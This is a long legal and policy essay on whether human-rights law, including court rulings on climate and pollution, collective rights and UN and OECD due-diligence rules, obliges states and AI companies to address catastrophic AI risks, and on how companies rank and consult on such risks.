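The European Court has considered climate change, a danger that affects everyone to some degree. A Swiss association of more than 2,000 women, with an average age of 73, complained that Switzerland was doing too little to reduce emissions. Four members also complained in their own names. Older people and women are among the groups most likely to fall ill or die from heat. One of the four had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day and had gone to hospital after another collapse during a heatwave.

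In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights explained why its usual approach to deciding who counts as a victim would not work for climate change. The Court sometimes accepts a complaint from anyone in a class of people with a legitimate personal interest in ending a situation, but with climate change that class could include virtually everybody. Defining victims broadly would draw judges into general climate policy, but too narrow a definition could leave people without recourse to the Court even when a government had obviously failed.

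Under the Court's test, an individual applicant must be intensely exposed to the effects of climate change and have a pressing need for individual protection because measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. The Court called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. The test is close to the second reading of "specific to each of them", which requires a person to be in more danger than others.

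The association succeeded, although its members had failed. To bring a climate case, an association must be lawfully established, have the defence of affected people's human rights as a dedicated purpose, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. It does not have to show that any of those people would count as a victim. The Court cited practical reasons, including the cost and complexity of climate litigation. It also thought that collective action might be one of the only ways for politically disadvantaged people to be heard, especially where today's decisions shift burdens onto later generations.

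After allowing the association to bring the case, the Court found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. It held that this article gives people a right to effective state protection from serious effects of climate change on their lives, health and well-being. States have wide freedom to choose their methods, but less over whether to set adequate goals. Switzerland had not set a numerical limit on its emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The Court also found that Switzerland had violated the right of access to a court, because Swiss judges had not seriously examined the association's case.

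An association worried about AI could not simply copy this strategy. The Court limited its new rule to climate change. It relied on strong evidence that warming already makes people ill and kills them, and on states' commitments under the Paris Agreement and other treaties. Evidence about the worst AI risks is much thinner, and no treaty sets comparable targets for reducing them.

### Poisoned land near Naples

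Early the next year, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that its rule for associations did not extend beyond climate change. The case concerned the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), an area of 90 municipalities around Naples and Caserta where about 2.9 million people live. Criminal groups, businesses and individuals had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste there for decades. The Court refused to hear five local associations. It accepted individual residents of the municipalities that Italy had officially listed as polluted, but turned away applicants who had not shown that they or their relatives had lived in one of them.

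Italy argued that nobody had proved the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness. The Court held that the residents did not need such proof. They faced a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, which could count as imminent because they had lived for years amid ongoing pollution. Taking a precautionary approach, the Court added that uncertainty about the effects on one person's health did not remove the state's duty to protect her. One of the most important parts of that duty was to find out how serious the risk was.

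Italy had therefore violated the right to life. *Putting Out Fires* (2025), by barristers at FTB Chambers, describes this as the Court's first such finding in a case about environmental pollution.

The European Court of Human Rights said that Italy should have assessed the contamination and dealt with it, studied its effects on health, acted against the dumping and given residents timely information. These tasks are much like the steps of human-rights due diligence, although here a government had to carry them out. *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025) lists the measures the court indicated, which include a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. The case shows that a state can have a duty to protect people from a danger with many sources, even when most of the people causing it are breaking the law.

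Like heatwaves, the pollution around Naples resembles a scattered risk, in which some people will almost certainly die but nobody can say who. A reactor accident or a nuclear strike is closer to a shared risk, because nobody dies in most years but a great many people might die in a single year. So far, complainants have had some success with scattered risks but have failed with shared ones.

These decisions are few and differ in other ways, so the pattern may not be a rule. Still, a simple explanation for it is that epidemiologists can estimate how many people die from heat or toxic waste, but nobody can count the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened. Population-wide risks from AI are mostly risks of such catastrophes.

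### Duties that exist before anyone can complain

Five nuclear cases failed, three because the complainants did not qualify as victims and the two about Swiss reactors because the right to a hearing did not apply. Neither the UN Committee nor the European Court ruled in any of them that the state had no duty to protect life.

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that had killed 39 people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act on the danger, so the duty to act must have existed before anyone died. But the residents might have found it hard to win a case in Strasbourg before the explosion. The Court said in the Swiss climate case that it can in theory examine a violation only after it has occurred,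 and that it considers future violations only in highly exceptional circumstances.

Ruling only after a disaster is tolerable for many dangers, because the judgment can help to prevent the next one. It does not work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to bring a complaint, and it works badly for an engineered pandemic. A state may therefore have a duty to guard against such events without any international court enforcing that duty in time.

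### Does the right to life oblige states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, think that it does. Their 2025 paper, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, starts from expert opinion, citing a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. There is no agreed probability that AI will cause human extinction, but they take it as generally accepted that the probability is above zero.

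Druzin and his co-authors then turn to the precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental law. In its usual form, it holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could lead to serious and irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law, which would bind states even without a treaty on AI. The right to life already requires states to take active steps to protect people. They combine this duty with the precautionary principle and conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

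The claim about the precautionary principle is the easiest to dispute. Druzin and colleagues themselves note that the principle's exact legal contours remain debated. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to decide whether it was a general principle of law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but did not say that it already was.

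The weak version of the precautionary principle only stops a government from using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. A strong version would prohibit an activity until someone had shown it to be safe, which would again lead to paralysis, since hardly any new technology could meet that standard. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that strong precaution gives no guidance, because regulation also creates risks. For example, slowing AI down might delay a treatment that would have saved lives.

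States may have a duty to act on AI even if the precautionary principle is not a general principle of law. General Comment 36 requires them to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life from private companies. In the Naples case, the European Court of Human Rights treated precaution as part of how the right to life works, without needing to decide precaution's status in international law generally. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice also held states to a due diligence standard.

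The harder problem in applying the Naples judgment to AI is that the uncertainty is of a different kind. Everyone in the Naples case agreed that dioxins and heavy metals are dangerous, and the doubt was about what they had done to particular people. Experts disagree about whether loss of control over AI is a danger at all. That is more like the possible collapse of the Pacific atolls, on which the UN Committee felt unable to take a view. The Naples judgment therefore gives limited support to a duty to prevent human extinction by AI, and better support to duties concerning AI-assisted cyberattacks, which have already happened, and biological weapons, which everyone agrees are deadly.

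A modest version of Druzin and colleagues' conclusion seems right. States probably have a duty to investigate serious AI risks and to take reasonable measures against those supported by good evidence. For loss of control, the case for a duty to investigate is stronger than the case for a duty to impose any particular restriction. The European Court usually leaves the choice of means to the state, so the right to life does not determine whether a government should use licensing, mandatory testing or something else.

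### Why companies do not inherit states' duties

Even if states must regulate AI, AI companies do not necessarily have the same duty. The Covenant and the European Convention are treaties between states, and individuals can bring complaints under them only against states. Criminals and businesses polluted the land around Naples, but residents could bring a case only against Italy, so the European Court of Human Rights ruled only on the state's failure to respond.

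There are good reasons for this separation. A government can protect its population by making laws, sending inspectors and punishing offenders, but a company has no such power over its competitors. If an AI developer had a state's full duty, it would have to protect the public from every other developer's models as well as its own. Governments also have to decide how much risk a society should accept in return for electricity or new medicines. The European Court gives them latitude in these decisions partly because voters can remove them. Voters have no such control over a company's board.

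States can still pass duties on to companies by writing them into national law. National judges can also use human rights to interpret a company's ordinary duty of care, as Dutch courts did in *Milieudefensie v. Shell*. Companies also have a responsibility to respect human rights under the Guiding Principles, regardless of national law.

This responsibility is narrower than a state's duty because it covers only harms in which the company is involved. But it can apply before a court would step in, since the company must assess potential adverse impacts even if they are not imminent and no one qualifies as a victim. An AI developer therefore could not rely on the nuclear cases to show that a small chance of catastrophe falls outside its due diligence. It could still point out that the commentary on Principle 18 describes the assessment in terms of specific people, and argue, as the Dutch government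 did, that a danger to everyone is a matter for politics.

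## Would a collective right fit better than individual rights?

Courts treat the right to life as something each person holds separately, which is part of what makes it persuasive to call a danger to everyone a matter for politics. But some other rights belong to groups. If a whole population had a right to protection from catastrophe, a company could not reply that the danger affects nobody in particular.

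### What makes a right collective

A collective right belongs to a group itself, rather than to each member separately. A people's right to govern itself is the standard example, because no member can exercise it alone. By contrast, when a thousand people sue together over the same polluted well, each still has her own claim. Some rights take both forms. As Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues explain in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025), individuals have a right to express themselves in their own language, while communities have a right to preserve their heritage and pass it on.

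The philosopher Joseph Raz explained in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) how a group can have a right that none of its members has. People may share an interest in a public good, such as clean air. One person's interest may be too slight to justify imposing a duty on anyone else, but everyone's interests together may be enough.

Raz's account would help with Smith's plan to pour his chemical into the river. Even if the risk to each person is too small to infringe her right, the million people exposed could together have a right to a clean river, because their combined interests justify stopping him. In the same way, humanity might have a right against a tiny chance that everyone dies, even if no single person has such a right.

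A group can hold a right that nobody can enforce. Article 1 of the 1966 Covenant gives all peoples a right to self-determination. But when the Lubicon Lake Band, an Indigenous community in Canada, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, the Committee held in 1990 that individuals could not use its procedure to claim a right belonging to peoples. A group may also be unable to rely on individual rights. In 2020 Ireland's Supreme Court struck down the government's climate plan because it lacked the detail that a statute required, but dismissed the human-rights arguments because the association bringing the case had no personal rights of its own. Four years later, the European Court allowed the Swiss association to bring its human-rights claim.

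A collective right can also be violated without any identified individual being harmed. In *Lhaka Honhat v. Argentina* (2020), Indigenous communities complained about settlers' cattle, fences and illegal logging on their ancestral land. According to Verfassungsblog's *Enhanced Due Diligence* (2025), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights stressed that environmental damage can violate collective and territorial rights even when no particular injured person can be identified. However, the settlers had already damaged the land, and a collective right does not by itself turn a danger that has never materialised into a violation.

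### The right to a healthy environment

The collective right that has advanced furthest in recent years is the right to a healthy environment. The Inter-American Court, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, recognised it in November 2017 in advisory opinion OC-23/17. The right has an individual side, because pollution can damage a person's health or kill her, and a collective side, because everyone depends on the same environment. The Court also held that a state can owe duties to people abroad if activity on its territory causes a violation of their rights.

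The UN Human Rights Council recognised the right to a healthy environment in resolution 48/13 in October 2021. The UN General Assembly followed on 28 July 2022 with resolution 76/300, *The human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment*, which passed by 161 votes to none, with 8 abstentions and 24 members not voting. OpenGlobalRights' *The end of the beginning* lists China, Russia, Iran and Ethiopia among the countries that abstained. The resolution addresses companies as well as states, according to UN News' *UN General Assembly declares access to clean and healthy environment* (2022).

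General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding. Before the vote, countries including Pakistan and Russia called the text a political declaration and noted that governments had no shared understanding of what the right contained.

### Two advisory opinions in 2025

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights what the climate emergency requires of states. The court answered in *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), its opinion OC-32/25, that states must act with "enhanced due diligence". This requires them to assess the risks in depth, take ambitious steps to avoid the worst outcomes, use the best available science and keep checking whether their measures work. They must also regulate and supervise companies' own due diligence. A state's duties depend on the particular risk, how vulnerable people are to it, and current scientific knowledge.

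The Court described the collective side of the right to a healthy environment as a value that states owe to present and future generations. It also derived a new right to a healthy climate. Most boldly, it found that international law contains a peremptory prohibition, one no state may set aside, on causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment. The Court reasoned that rights which already have peremptory status would be worthless on a planet that could not support life.

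The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, gave its own climate opinion on 23 July 2025. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, explains that the Court set a standard of "stringent" due diligence. A state must do its utmost, using all means reasonably available to it, and must actively seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk. The more probable and serious the possible harm, the more the state must do. Even an activity that is insignificant alone can trigger the duty, because the danger comes from total emissions.

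States owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so even a state that has suffered no special damage may hold another responsible for a breach. Individuals can generally do so only if a treaty gives them a way to complain. A state can also be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, according to ELAW's extracts from the opinion, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*.

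Lawyers disagree about what legal status the International Court gave the right to a healthy environment. The Court called the right "inherent in the enjoyment of other human rights". David Boyd, a former UN special rapporteur on the environment, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Right Foundational to Humanity’s Existence* (2025) that this makes the right binding and ends the debate. Foster, in *A Human Right to a Clean, Healthy and Sustainable Environment*, is more cautious. The Court left the right out of its formal conclusions and did not call it customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Several governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom and India, had rejected customary status for the right in 2022. Foster's reading seems better, since three of the Court's judges wrote separately in favour of recognising the right as custom.

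### Peoples' rights in the African Charter

Africa has had binding collective rights for much longer. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981), which almost every African state has ratified, gives peoples as well as individuals rights. Four of its articles are especially relevant:

- Article 21: to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources
- Article 22: to economic, social and cultural development
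- Article 23: to national and international peace and security
- Article 24: to a satisfactory environment favourable to their development

In 2001 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under the Charter, found that Nigeria had violated Articles 21 and 24 through oil pollution in Ogoniland, in the Niger Delta. Two NGOs had brought the case on behalf of the Ogoni people. Unlike the European Court and the UN Committee, the Commission welcomed this as an *actio popularis*, a case brought in the public interest by someone who need not be a victim. It held that Article 24 required the government to allow independent monitoring and to demand published impact studies before major industrial projects.

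Article 23 of the African Charter comes closest to protecting people from an AI catastrophe, since an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid would threaten a country's security. But the African Commission has applied it to armed conflict, including the occupation of eastern Congo by neighbouring armies, and would have to interpret it much more broadly to cover the release of an AI model. The Charter also does not define a "people". The Ogoni are a people by most accounts, but humanity as a whole would be a new kind of claimant. And the Charter binds only African states, while most developers of frontier AI are in the United States and China.

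### Does the right to a healthy environment reach AI?

For data centres, the answer is yes. Suppose a company cools its servers with water from a dry region's aquifer and runs them on gas power. Engineers can meter the water and calculate the emissions. The people who depend on the aquifer have a claim to safe water, and the emissions add to a global problem that the two 2025 opinions directly address. Without any new right, a government could require an impact assessment before construction, and the company could include the same questions in its due diligence.

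An engineered pandemic fits less well. People fear illness and death from it, which the rights to life and health already cover, so it would be a strain to argue that a pathogen spreading through air or animals degrades the environment. Loss of control over AI is even further from environmental damage. Besides people's lives, it threatens humanity's ability to decide its own future, which is more like self-determination than clean air.

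The courts' reasoning might also support a right to protection from AI catastrophe, but such a right would be hard to limit. Both courts argued that people cannot enjoy their other rights without a healthy environment. People also could not enjoy them after a catastrophe that killed most of humanity or left machines in charge. But many things are preconditions for enjoying rights, including adequate harvests, working courts and the absence of large asteroid impacts. If each became a separate human right, the list would have no obvious end. The International Court could also point to regional treaties, recognition in the laws of more than 100 states, and the General Assembly's vote, and no comparable support exists for a right concerning AI catastrophe.

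Causation is also harder to show for AI risk than for climate change. The International Court requires a state to repair damage only if there is a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the damage and the state's wrongful conduct. Foster explains that the Court thought such a link could be shown for climate change because scientists can connect emissions with worse heatwaves, floods and droughts, and can estimate how much each state has emitted. AI risk has no unit of measurement like a tonne of carbon dioxide, so nobody can say that one company's model accounts for 3% of the chance of an engineered pandemic, or add up the contributions of several models to a loss of control that has never happened.

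The duty to prevent harm transfers better to AI, at least as a model, because it begins before anyone can prove damage and becomes more demanding as the danger becomes more likely or more serious. States probably have a duty under the right to life to investigate AI risks, but the International Court's opinion supports that duty only indirectly because the court was describing a duty to protect the environment.

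### Smuha's case for borrowing from environmental law

Lawmakers can copy the procedures of environmental law without extending the right to a healthy environment. Smuha (2021) argues for this in *Beyond the individual* and begins by distinguishing three types of harm. Suppose police use a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. A person it misidentifies suffers individual harm. The harms to everyone in that position add up to collective harm. Smuha says there is also societal harm, because everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

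Smuha's "collective harm" is a sum of individual injuries. A collective right in Raz's sense would mainly protect people against what Smuha calls "societal harm". Her examples of societal harm include election manipulation, which damages democracy, and opaque AI systems in public administration, which weaken the rule of law.

She gives three reasons why people seldom stop such harms by enforcing their own rights. They may not know that a system has affected them (she calls this the knowledge gap problem). They may find the harm to themselves too small to be worth a lawsuit (the threshold problem). Or they may have agreed to the system's use in return for some service, without caring what it does to others (the egocentrism problem). Pollution raises similar difficulties, because its effects can take years to appear and thousands of discharges may cause harm even if a single one does not.

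From European environmental law Smuha takes three remedies:

- Public authorities would enforce standards, and developers and users of AI systems that could harm society would have to publish impact assessments. For some systems, the public could comment on them.
- A public body would monitor AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the environment.
- Anyone could obtain information, take part in public decisions about AI, and challenge unlawful ones in court, without showing personal harm.

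Smuha was writing mainly about damage to institutions, so population-wide risks fit her categories unevenly. A pandemic would harm society, but most of the harm would be individual deaths. The three problems she describes fit these risks much better. Outsiders rarely see a developer's test results, few people would sue over a one-in-a-million risk, and users who accept a model's terms of service cannot consent for their neighbours.

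Smuha's remedies would therefore be useful here too, with some changes. The right to challenge a decision without showing personal harm would remove the obstacle that defeated the Dutch and Tahitian complainants. Full publication would be unwise, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a dangerous pathogen could help an attacker. Smuha accepts exceptions for national security and business secrets. She also admits that the analogy with environmental harm does not always hold, because an oil spill is easier to measure than damage to the rule of law. The probability of losing control over AI is harder to measure than either.

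The EU has adopted the AI Act since Smuha described this gap, but *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), finds that the gap remains. EU rules still miss the cumulative effects on society of individually lawful AI systems, according to the analysis.

### Who is owed what?

A common objection to collective rights is that they blur who owes what to whom. If a factory poisons my well, I can demand that it stop, accept a settlement or let the matter go. If humanity has a right against AI catastrophe, it is unclear who can do any of these things. A majority might accept the risk for the sake of new medicines while a minority refuses. The developers' staff are also part of humanity, so they would be on both sides of the claim. A government might also claim to speak for its people and use their collective right to override individual rights.

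Defenders of a collective right can reply that the law already lets someone act for a diffuse group. Any state may invoke climate duties owed to all states, and a qualified association may bring a climate case before the European Court of Human Rights. A duty can also be precise without specifying whom it protects, as in "Publish a risk assessment before release." And a collective right need not replace individual ones. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* describes the new right to a healthy climate as protecting both a shared interest in a stable climate and each person's chance to thrive in one.

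This reply works well for deciding who may complain and what a company must do. It works less well for consent and settlement, because an association that can bring a case has no authority to accept a risk or settle a claim for everyone else. So a collective right could help enforce precautions against AI risks, but it would not determine how much risk is acceptable.

### Proposals for a new right

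The most developed recent proposal for new human rights on AI mostly does not address catastrophe. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025) suggests seven rights, covering access to AI systems, privacy, algorithmic bias, transparency, manipulation, human decision-making and accountability for harm. Shany treats safety mainly as a quality that systems should have before people gain access to them, and as a reason for limiting access. The right to accountability is a form of the existing right to a remedy.

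Shany considers enforcement that depends on individual victims largely ineffective, because many of AI's effects are dispersed and hard to see. He also reports that many human-rights specialists resist new rights because they fear "rights inflation", in which a longer list of rights weakens those already on it.

Shany's proposal is a white paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and has no legal force. He recommends starting with non-binding standards and presents the seven rights as an invitation to debate. The right to a healthy environment also began with non-binding texts. The Stockholm Declaration alluded to it in 1972, and the General Assembly recognised it fifty years later.

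## How does due diligence rank an unlikely catastrophe?

Suppose an AI developer accepts that a small chance of catastrophe is a potential impact on the right to life. It will also have other impacts to address, such as biased decisions, leaked data and mistreated workers at its suppliers. If it cannot address them all at once, it has to decide which to address first.

### The ranking rules

Under Principle 24, a company that has to set priorities should start with the impacts that are most severe, or that would become impossible to remedy if it delayed its response. The United Nations adds in its commentary that severity is relative here, so a company compares its impacts with one another. The company may not rank the rights themselves, for instance by treating privacy as less important than free speech.

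Delay can matter even when an impact is not the most severe. A 2012 United Nations guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may move away to find other jobs if the company takes too long to reinstate them. An AI developer that plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) faces a stricter deadline. It has to test for dangerous abilities before publication, because it cannot recall the weights once strangers have copied them.

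Many risk managers give probability about as much importance as severity. The United Nations rejects this approach for human rights. Under its guide, low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe impact less priority. A checklist in the guide includes whether companies prioritize severe potential impacts "regardless of" their probability. Elsewhere, the guide allows probability to help set the order of priority "in some circumstances", but doesn't list them.

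The guide also rules out simply comparing what prevention would cost a company with what being held to account would cost it. This matters for catastrophes because a company that would be bankrupt or gone afterwards has little to fear from lawsuits.

The OECD's 2018 general guidance takes the same position. For most subjects, such as bribery, companies rank impacts by severity and likelihood together, but for human rights, severity matters more than likelihood. For example, a power facility may prioritize protection against natural disasters, even if they are less likely than other problems, because people could die.

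The OECD's 2026 guidance on AI is less clear. Box 2.2 defines the significance of an impact as a function of its likelihood and severity, without giving a formula. Its example is an AI system with one risk that is less likely but very severe and another that is very likely but less severe. The box gives no rule for choosing between them, but says the developer should show that it is considering and monitoring both, and that it can respond to whichever it "considers most significant at that time".

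Box 2.2 also doesn't repeat the 2018 rule about human rights. The OECD describes its earlier due diligence framework as the foundation of the AI guidance, so severity probably still comes first. But a company that preferred to start with the more likely risk could use the box's wording to defend that choice.

### Two risks and three methods

Consider an imaginary developer that sells a system for deciding welfare claims and also offers a general-purpose model. It faces two risks over the coming year:

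- **Risk A:** a 20% chance that bias in the welfare system wrongly deprives 5,000 families of their benefits.
- **Risk B:** a 0.1% chance that someone uses the general-purpose model to cause a pandemic that kills a million people.

Risk A resembles an example of an impact's scope in Table 2.3 of the OECD's AI guidance, in which biased recommendations end financial aid for thousands of families.

If the developer ranks by severity, B comes first. Death is graver than lost income, B would harm far more people, and death is irreversible. Risk A is still serious, since a family that loses its benefits may lose its home, and paying the missed benefits later may not get the home back.

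If due diligence ranks risks by expected harm, it counts 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000 families losing benefits for A and 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths for B. The numbers are equal, so B ranks first if a death is worse than a family's loss of benefits.

Many companies instead score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, then multiply the two scores in a five-by-five matrix. An assessor might reasonably give risk A a 4 for likelihood and a 3 for severity, and risk B a 1 for likelihood and a 5 for severity. Risk A now ranks first, with a score of 12 to B's 5.

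| Method | Risk A (benefits) | Risk B (pandemic) | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious, partly reparable | A million deaths | B |
| Expected harm | 1,000 families | 1,000 deaths | B |
| Five-by-five matrix | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 | A |

The matrix reverses the order because it multiplies ranks as if they were quantities. This shrinks the difference in likelihood between the two risks, and shrinks the difference in severity far more. Risk A is 200 times as likely as B, and its likelihood score is four times as high. Risk B's severity score is less than twice as high as A's, although B would have 200 times as many victims, counting each family as one, and would do much worse harm to each.

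The top severity score also covers harm of unlimited size, so Risk B would still score 5 if it killed all 8 billion people. A risk with the lowest likelihood score can reach at most 5 overall, so a minor fault that happens now and then (3 × 2 = 6) would rank above a risk of human extinction with that likelihood score.

A company can correct for this by prioritizing every risk with the top severity score, however unlikely it is. Alternatively, it can make each step on both scales a tenfold increase and add the scores instead of multiplying them, which roughly ranks risks by expected harm if the scales extend far enough. The OECD doesn't prescribe a matrix, but it suggests that companies set thresholds for low, medium and high severity and likelihood, which a company could easily turn into a matrix with the same fault.

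### A probability nobody can measure

For Risk A, the developer could run its system on several thousand old claims and count the mistakes. It cannot check the 0.1% for Risk B this way, because nobody has a reliable frequency for an event that has never happened. The OECD's Table 2.3 does not help, because both of its examples of likelihood depend on harm or misuse that people have already reported. One example is numerous reports of people misusing similar systems, and the other is a chatbot that 20% of users say has shared violent content.

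Waiting for a track record would take far too long. Even if the yearly chance of catastrophe stayed the same, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the chance was below 0.1%. But the chance does change, because developers keep releasing more capable models.

Evaluators can instead ask experts for estimates, a method called expert elicitation. They often divide the path to disaster into steps. For Risk B, experts might put the chance that a capable group tries to cause a pandemic at 50%, the chance that the model gives the group essential help at 10%, the chance that the group then makes a working pathogen at 20%, and the chance that the release kills a million people at 10%. Multiplying these invented figures gives an overall chance of 0.1%.

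If each of the four estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.006% to 1.6%, and the expected deaths from about 60 to 16,000. At the bottom of that range, B has the greater expected harm only if one death is worse than about 16 families losing their benefits. Most people would probably still put B first, but a slightly larger error could change the answer. It is also hard to tell which experts to trust, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind to score their forecasts against. Elicitation is still useful for finding the step where a safeguard would reduce the risk most.

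Frontier AI developers also use capability thresholds. They describe a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon, and test each new model for it. If a model has the ability, or the tests cannot rule it out, they apply stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

A laboratory can test a model's capabilities without being able to observe how often pandemics follow. But a capability threshold does not give the probability of harm, because it leaves out whether anyone will try to misuse the model and whether they will succeed. Companies also usually choose their own thresholds, so they can set them too high.

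Even so, capability thresholds fit well with the UN's rule of ranking risks by severity first, which has a weakness of its own. Applied literally, the rule would put every imaginable catastrophe at the top of the list, however absurd. It would also rank extinction through loss of control above an engineered pandemic that killed a million people, although the evidence for the pandemic risk is stronger. A company therefore needs a way to decide which catastrophes to take seriously. The OECD asks companies to consider known or reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses, and a capability test provides evidence of what is foreseeable. Once a risk meets that standard, the company can rank it by severity without a precise probability. Regulators of hazardous industries often set numerical limits instead.

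### Measuring severity and likelihood in a model

In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tried to turn the UN's criteria into measurements of a model's behaviour. An evaluator chooses a task in which the model could affect people's rights, measures how it performs, and then interprets the results for each right. Scale becomes a score for how bad an output is. Scope depends on which groups the output affects. Likelihood is the proportion of outputs that are undesirable. The evaluator later considers this proportion together with how often people use the model for that task.

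Raman and colleagues do not measure irremediability separately. They argue that whether a harm can be put right depends on the organisation using the model, so they consider it only when interpreting the results.

They tested the method on political journalism. During a televised debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. The researchers collected 14 news articles related to the claim and asked five models to write headlines for them, using 12 versions of the instructions. They then checked whether each headline explicitly called the claim false, only implied it was, or did neither. Because there were so many headlines, they sorted them by keyword, which matched their own hand labels about 79% of the time.

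Overall, 53.3% of the headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% did so implicitly and 18.5% did not correct it. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Explicit correction | No correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 17.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 23.3% |

Claude explicitly corrected the claim most often, but when it didn't, 72.8% of its headlines mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4o. Raman and colleagues treated this as a wider scope of harm, because an uncorrected headline that names Haitians could encourage hostility towards them. For the right of access to information, they rated the overall scale and likelihood as medium and the scope as high. They also noted that many readers would see a headline on social media but never see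 a correction.

These models are now old, and the test covered only one false claim, in English. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements may not transfer to other fields. Still, the study shows that an evaluator can measure parts of a human-rights assessment numerically and use the results to compare models.

The method could detect only part of what leads to a catastrophe. For example, an evaluator could count how often a model complies with requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, but compliance is only one step on the path to a pandemic. Rare failures would also be easy to miss. If a model gave no dangerous answers in 10,000 independent trials, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 0.03%, or 300 in every million such requests. And because the method doesn't measure irremediability, the evaluator could not tell from the numbers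 alone whether a harm is one that an editor can correct or one that nobody can.

### Does catastrophe crowd out other harms?

One objection to ranking by severity is that catastrophe will always come first. A developer could spend its whole budget on pandemics that may never happen while families lose their benefits now. It might even prefer to, because a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims who can sue.

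The United Nations answers that ranking only sets the order in which a company acts. The company remains accountable for all its impacts, and once it has addressed the most severe ones, it should move on to the next most severe. It should also remember that a lesser harm can get worse if neglected.

This answer works well for a factory that can clean a river and then turn to something else, but less well for a developer, which will never finish dealing with the risk of catastrophe while it keeps building more capable models. If the developer had to finish before moving on, it would never get to the families.

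But Principle 24 applies only when a company cannot reasonably address everything at once. A large AI developer would struggle to show that it could not afford both biosecurity tests and an audit of its welfare system, especially since the two need different specialists. According to the OECD, a company's duties to stop causing harm and to help repair it apply however it ranks its risks. If the system begins to cancel benefits wrongly, the developer cannot use Risk B as an excuse for leaving it running.

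The opposite danger, that a company will rank an unlikely catastrophe too low, seems at least as great. Present harms produce complaints, statistics and lawsuits, so a company that relies on past reports or a five-by-five risk matrix will tend to rank them above a catastrophe for which there is no record.

Ranking an unlikely catastrophe first may still change little about what a developer does. In its AI guidance, the OECD calls for a company to stop development and deployment when significant impacts are imminent or severe harms are already occurring. A 0.1% chance of a pandemic meets neither condition, so the developer could rank Risk B first, take some steps to reduce it, and keep selling the model.

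## Whom can a company consult when everyone is affected?

A factory doing due diligence can consult the villages downstream, but an AI developer assessing the risk of a pandemic would have to consult 8 billion people, most of whom have never used its model. How serious this problem is depends on why the company is consulting people.

### What consultation is for

One reason to consult people is to learn facts. Villagers near a factory know which wells their children drink from, and its engineers probably don't. Another reason is fairness, since people whom a decision could hurt should have a say in it. In a few settings a company also needs consent, which gives people the power to refuse. Patients have that power in medicine, and Indigenous peoples have a version of it, called free, prior and informed consent, over some projects on their land. Principle 18 requires consultation but not consent.

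In its AI guidance, the OECD calls engagement meaningful if it is two-way, in good faith and responsive to people's views. People should receive timely, truthful and complete information, and should be able to comment before the company makes major decisions that may affect them. A developer that fixed its release date before asking anyone would not meet this standard.

When a company cannot consult people directly, the UN's list of substitutes includes independent experts and civil society groups, and the OECD adds trade unions. Consulting substitutes works well for learning facts. A virologist can tell a developer more about how an outbreak starts than a thousand randomly chosen people could. It works less well for giving people a say, because although a union can speak for its members, nobody chose the virologist to speak for humanity, and she may accept more or less risk than most people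 would. Consulting substitutes also cannot secure people's consent, since an expert has no authority to accept a danger for somebody else.

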